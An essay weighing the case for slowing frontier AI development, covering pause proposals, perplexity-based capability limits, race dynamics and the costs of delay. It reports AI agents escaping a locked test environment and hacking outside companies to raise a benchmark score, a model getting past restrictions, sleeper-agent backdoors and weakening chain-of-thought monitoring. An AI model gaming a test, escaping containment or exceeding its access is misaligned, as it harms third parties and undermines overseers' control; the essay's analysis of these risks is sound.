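Marcus wants a pause largely because he thinks language models understand too little, while many people inside the AI companies want a slowdown because they think the models understand a great deal. Both positions depend on the premise that nobody understands these systems well enough to know what they will do in new situations.

If a model doesn't understand what it writes, it will fail in cases unlike those in its training, and because its answers will still be fluent, users will get no warning. A hospital that relies on such a model takes a risk it can't measure. If a model does understand, it can make plans and carry them out, so the danger depends on what it is trying to achieve, which nobody can reliably check. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a case that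 OpenAI disclosed in July. The company's AI agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. The agents clearly knew a lot about computer security, and the problem was how they used that knowledge.

Both versions of the argument depend on the premise that people don't understand the models well enough. If engineers could predict where an unreliable model would fail, they could keep it away from those tasks, and if they could verify a capable model's aims, they could decide whether to trust it. New evidence that models understand therefore only changes which danger matters more. It neither refutes nor establishes the case for slowing down. Supporters have to show separately that people's ignorance of the models is serious and that the possible harm is large.

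The two versions also suggest different remedies. An unreliable model does most of its damage once people depend on it, so restricting its use may be enough. A capable model with the wrong aims can cause harm while its developers are still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did, so there is a reason to restrict development too.

### What the main calls ask for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the best-known call to slow down in March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 appeared. Its open letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter also asked governments to impose a pause if the labs would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk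 and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks.

The letter also called for going further only once there was confidence that a system's effects would be positive and its risks manageable. A six-month pause is easy to check, but its length has no particular connection to how long that confidence would take to develop. No leading lab announced a pause. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5, so a six-month pause might have changed little there.

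In October 2025, the institute organised a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The prohibition would not cover ordinary chatbots. The statement sets no time limit and doesn't define consensus. Language researchers split almost evenly in 2022 on whether a model trained on text could understand language at all, so agreement on how to control a superintelligence could take a very long time. Supporters would reply that the lack of agreement is a reason not to build one.

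On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. It disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. In July, employees of the leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Decoder points out that they asked for the ability to pause if it became necessary, not for an immediate pause.

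"An Alien Mind", by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, followed on September 6. He describes AI as "grown more than designed", because training repeats a simple optimisation step using an enormous amount of computing power. Researchers can find small mechanisms in the result, as neuroscientists do in a brain, but Pachocki says nobody can fully understand its overall behaviour. He calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments, and says their results sometimes surprise the company and become harder to interpret as models improve.

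Pachocki's central worry is *generalisation*, how a model extends what it learned in training to new situations. He says there is no satisfactory theory of it, and he doubts that researchers can develop one soon without more powerful AI. He also says the two main ways of giving models good values are fragile. Developers can reward good behaviour during training, but the result depends on how many kinds of situation the training covers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, broke into computers but still followed a rule against manipulating people. Developers can also train a model on text that encourages good behaviour, but if later training rewards it for achieving very hard goals, it may learn to adjust its good-sounding reasoning to fit those goals.

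Pachocki concludes that no lab has solved these problems well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety bars, meaning standards a developer must meet before continuing. He also says OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by mid-August the company's researchers were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

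A week later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He added that "progress will still seem fast". In November he committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this almost worthless. He had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe choice is to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. If it took six more generations of Claude to reach dangerous capabilities, the waiting periods would add up to only 84 days. Anthropic calls the rule a small first step, and it does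 give testers two weeks before a new model starts helping to build the next one. Slowing down would be enough if AI developers could see danger far enough ahead to stop in time, but Häggström thinks they can't.

On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a series of limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they warn that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if it is perfectly aligned, meaning it tries to do what people want. A lab would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.

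Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen if one didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes its immediate effect, but the principle puts the burden of proof on the developer, which most current rules do not. Constantin also reports that OpenAI says it suspended work on its strongest models in September because one of its agents had broken out of a training environment. A company can evidently stop, although OpenAI was reacting to an incident rather than applying a limit it had set beforehand.

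| Call | What it would slow or stop | What would allow developers to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months, shared protocols, and confidence in good effects and manageable risks |
| Statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |
| Pachocki, September 2026 | Scaling at maximum speed | Shared safety bars |
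| Anthropic's rule, November 2026 | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Passing each capability limit | Proof of sufficient safeguards |

### Measuring capability

A capability limit needs a measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests *perplexity*, which comes from the same penalty that developers use in pretraining. The average penalty on a test text is the loss, and perplexity converts it to a more intuitive scale:

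$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Under Pachocki's plan, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. Of the proposals, this comes closest to making people's understanding of AI the condition for continuing.

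Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss does not capture what a model gains from *reinforcement learning*, the later training that rewards good results. For example, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have the same loss, about 0.904 (a perplexity of about 2.5), but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. Kaplan also warned that capping loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. That could make matters worse, because Anthropic blames Claude's habit of getting past restrictions on training that rewards workarounds.

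OpenAI's own models support Kaplan's objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although they were released almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's perplexity would have permitted nearly all of the progress between them. Mowshowitz also notes that labs divide text into tokens differently, which affects the scores. Suppose two models receive the same total penalty of 120 on the same page, but one divides the page into 120 tokens and the other into 100. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 1.2, and their perplexities are about 2.7 and 3.3, although they predict the page equally well.

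Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much a cap would slow progress. Among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open frontier. If that held for the leading labs under a cap, an improvement that now takes 12 months would take about 23, with an uncertainty range of 16 to 34. Ivanov is unsure that the result would carry over, and a cap would give labs a strong reason to put more effort into whatever it did not restrict.

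A better argument for perplexity is that it may help track one way in which models are becoming harder to monitor, even if it is a poor measure of overall capability. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. A lab could combine perplexity with tests of the finished model, so that gains from reinforcement learning count too.

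### Defence against other AI

Pachocki calls the need for defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and defenders need good models to find and fix weaknesses first. OpenAI's policy team describes a "defenders window", a limited period in which the best models can help defenders before similar ones become widely available. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach the level of today's best.

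How a pause would affect defenders depends on who joins it. Suppose open models trail the leading labs' models by eight months, so defenders can use each new model for eight months before attackers can get an equivalent. If the leading labs alone stop for six months, defenders still get the full eight months with the current model. But the open developers will be only two months behind when the labs produce the next one, so defenders will have less time with it before attackers catch up. If the open developers slow down as well, defenders will lose less of that time or none.

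Kahn calls the defence argument circular because it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. It isn't strictly circular, since a trustworthy model could protect people from a dangerous one, but it assumes that developers can tell which kind they have built. A company that gives a model access to every hospital network to protect them needs to be very sure of the model's aims. Pachocki himself says defence must not become an excuse for recklessness. The argument is stronger for giving defenders wide access to existing models than for training new ones that nobody can monitor.

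### Rivals who continue

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to a less careful one, and a country that does so may lose military or economic power. Amodei accepts that not building AI could put it in the hands of authoritarian governments. In the United States, this objection usually concerns China.

Game theorists call the basic problem a *prisoner's dilemma*. In this illustration, two labs each choose to slow down or race, and the numbers show how good each outcome is for Lab A. Lab B's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

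| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Lab A races | 4 | 1 |

Lab A does better by racing whatever Lab B does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if Lab B slows down and 1 instead of 0 if Lab B races. The same is true for Lab B, so both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they slowed down. They can reach that outcome only if someone enforces an agreement to slow down.

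Now suppose that a lab racing alone would run a serious risk of losing control of its own AI, which lowers the 4 to 2. Lab A then prefers to slow down if it expects Lab B to slow down, and to race if it expects Lab B to race. Neither lab has to act against its own interest to slow down, but each has to be confident that the other will do the same. So a government's willingness to slow down depends partly on how dangerous it believes its own AI to be, and better evidence about how these systems behave could change its mind.

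Countries need inspections to be confident that others are keeping to an agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's sites, and the two countries destroyed about 2,700 missiles. Training the largest models requires enormous data centres, which inspectors could find. They would have more trouble checking what software runs there, or noticing improvements that reduce the computing power needed.

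In Tribe's *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (2026), Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University of Wellington, would love to see a global agreement but finds it hard to imagine in the current political climate. He contrasts the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer, with the Paris Agreement, which aimed to limit warming to 1.5°C but did not succeed. Industry had clear and relatively cheap alternatives to the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. AI is more like fossil fuel, because nothing else offers countries the same advantages.

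The objection is therefore strong against an indefinite pause by one company or country, but weaker against a slowdown that uses up only part of a lead or takes effect only when rivals join. In July, lab employees were asking for a slowdown that depends on rivals joining, and it could be ready before anyone needed it.

### What a delay would cost

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anyone who expects AI to speed up medicine has to accept that slowing AI down could lead to more deaths.

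A rough calculation shows what the comparison depends on. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AI would lead to treatments preventing 1% of these deaths and that a slowdown delayed the treatments by six months. The delay would cost about 300,000 lives. Suppose also that uncontrolled AI might cause a catastrophe that killed 1% of the world's eight billion people. The slowdown would save more lives than it cost, on average, if it reduced the probability of that catastrophe by more than

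$$\frac{300{,}000}{80{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.4 \text{ percentage points}.$$

These figures are invented, and people's real estimates differ from them by much more than a factor of ten in both directions. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is nearly impossible should reject the slowdown, and someone who puts its probability at 10% should accept it if it would remove even a twentieth of the risk. The calculation also counts only deaths, so it omits the economic growth a slowdown would delay and the loss of human control it might prevent.

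How much people would lose from a slowdown depends a lot on what stops. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models during a slowdown in training, and new drugs would still need years of clinical trials. People would lose more under Marcus's proposal to stop deploying generative AI, because it would take away tools they already rely on.

### Studying stronger models, and the risk of a sudden jump

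Some researchers object that people can't learn to control advanced AI without building it. Pachocki says progress on safety has usually been closely tied to progress in AI generally. Training models on human ratings was essential to making early assistants behave well, and monitoring a chain of thought became possible only after companies had built models that write one. In an earlier statement, OpenAI argued that studying safety empirically could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches recursive self-improvement.

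Existing models still offer plenty to study. Researchers took until 2026 to find out how readable the neurons of ordinary language models are, and they learned a great deal from a network that plays Othello. But a small network can't show how a model learns to manipulate its own reasoning, which is one of the problems that worry Pachocki most. The objection is a good reason to build some stronger models, but not to build them quickly, because a lab could train one, keep it inside the company, and study it thoroughly before training the next.

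OpenAI hopes to speed up alignment research by building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and working with it. People would then have to judge safety research done by a system whose own safety is in question. If they couldn't, a flawed model could pass its flaws on to its successors. In a statement Kahn quotes, the company admits that it does not yet know how to safely get "all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

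A pause on training could also end in a sudden jump in scale. Chips would keep improving and companies would keep buying them, so the first lab to resume could train a far larger model than before. If the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold a year, a six-month pause allows a jump of $4^{0.5} = 2$ times, and a two-year pause allows a jump of $4^2 = 16$ times. Without the two-year pause, labs would have trained models with two, four and eight times the original computing power and learned something from each.

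This is a serious problem for a pause that expires with nothing to follow it, as the one in the 2023 letter could have. A better rule would require developers to scale up in steps after the pause, testing a model at each step. Altman and Brockman's successive limits would have this effect if the measure worked, though a lab may not know a model's full abilities until training is finished. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, but they would still want many to serve customers.

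### Technologies that people used before they understood them

One objection to slowing down is that people who want to understand AI before using it are asking for something that medicine has never required. In October 1846, a Boston dentist used ether to put a patient to sleep before surgery, and within months surgeons in Europe were using it too. Researchers still debate exactly how general anaesthetics produce unconsciousness. If doctors had waited for a theory, patients would have been awake during operations for well over a century longer.

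Careful testing can substitute for a theory of how something works. In a drug trial, researchers give a small dose to a few volunteers, then larger doses to more people, and compare patients who received the drug with similar patients who did not. Doctors keep reporting side effects after the drug goes on sale. This testing shows how often the drug helps and harms people like those in the trial, even though it does not explain how the drug works.

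But the method relies on a lot of background knowledge. Doctors in 1846 had no theory of anaesthesia, but they knew that the next patient's body would work much like the last one's. Even in medicine, relying on such knowledge can go wrong. The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957 without testing its effects on unborn children. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe deformities before the company withdrew it in 1961. The drug affected unborn children differently from the people who had taken it in tests, and nobody had a theory that would have predicted this.

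With AI, testers know much less about which cases are alike. Testers could have run three million prompts dated 2023 on the "sleeper agent" models without finding a flaw, and their statistics would have been useless for prompts dated 2024, the year that triggered the hidden behaviour. A theory of generalisation would help by identifying which differences between cases change a model's behaviour. Without one, testers have to guess which differences to try.

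AI also differs from drugs in how harm spreads. A drug usually harms people one at a time, so doctors can see a pattern and stop prescribing it. Millions of copies of a model share the same faults and can all fail in the same week. An AI agent can also harm people who never agreed to use it, for example by breaking into a company's network.

Testing therefore carries over well to a fixed model with a narrow job, where users make similar requests and a person can correct mistakes, but badly to an agent that does many kinds of work with little supervision. Since no theory is available, Pachocki thinks the ability to check alignment methods by experiment is arguably even more important than the methods themselves. OpenAI's main way of checking is to monitor chains of thought, which is becoming less reliable.

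### What would end a slowdown

None of the calls to slow down specifies how much people would have to understand. A complete theory is too much to ask, at least for now. If Pachocki is right that researchers may need more powerful AI to develop a theory of generalisation, a slowdown that lasted until they had one could prevent them from ever developing it. Anthropic's aim of detecting most model problems by 2027 might not be enough, since even one missed problem could be dangerous.

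A more practical condition would be to require accurate predictions of a model's behaviour. Before each release, outside researchers could predict how often the model would evade restrictions in new situations chosen by someone else. If they predicted one evasion in 10,000 attempts and testers found 30, the lab would have to delay the release. Accurate predictions for several models in a row would show that people understood how training shaped behaviour, even if they couldn't explain every neuron. Regulators could demand greater accuracy for models with more power to act. The method would still depend on choosing the right situations, and it would reveal little about dangers that appear only in more capable models.

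Who decides whether a lab has met the condition matters just as much. The labs know their models best, but they have the most to gain from a favourable verdict. On September 29, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) sums up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

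Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for slowing it. Lensen likewise advises some scepticism, because companies may use warnings about AI as marketing or to keep out new competitors. The warnings may still be true, but these motives are a good reason to have someone other than the companies set the standard and decide who has met it.

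Pachocki suggests that independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce safety bars. Any of them would need access to unreleased models, enough expertise to test them, and the authority to stop a company that failed. Governments may also struggle to keep up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If an agency needed two years to review a model, the developer would usually have replaced it by then.

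A safety standard doesn't always require understanding. In 1974, leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the altered microbes could cause disease. At a meeting in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk. One was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The biologists still didn't know how dangerous the experiments were, but they had found a way to limit the damage if their estimates were wrong.

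AI developers can do something similar by cutting a model off from the internet, limiting what it can change, and requiring a person to approve important actions. These measures can be enough for a model that is worse than its developers at finding ways around them. But unlike weakened bacteria, AI agents can look for a way out, and OpenAI's agents found one from an environment that the company had locked. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that the risk of losing control depends partly on how well developers can see what a model is doing. As a model gets better at breaking out, its safety depends more on whether it will try, which developers can't learn by testing the restrictions.
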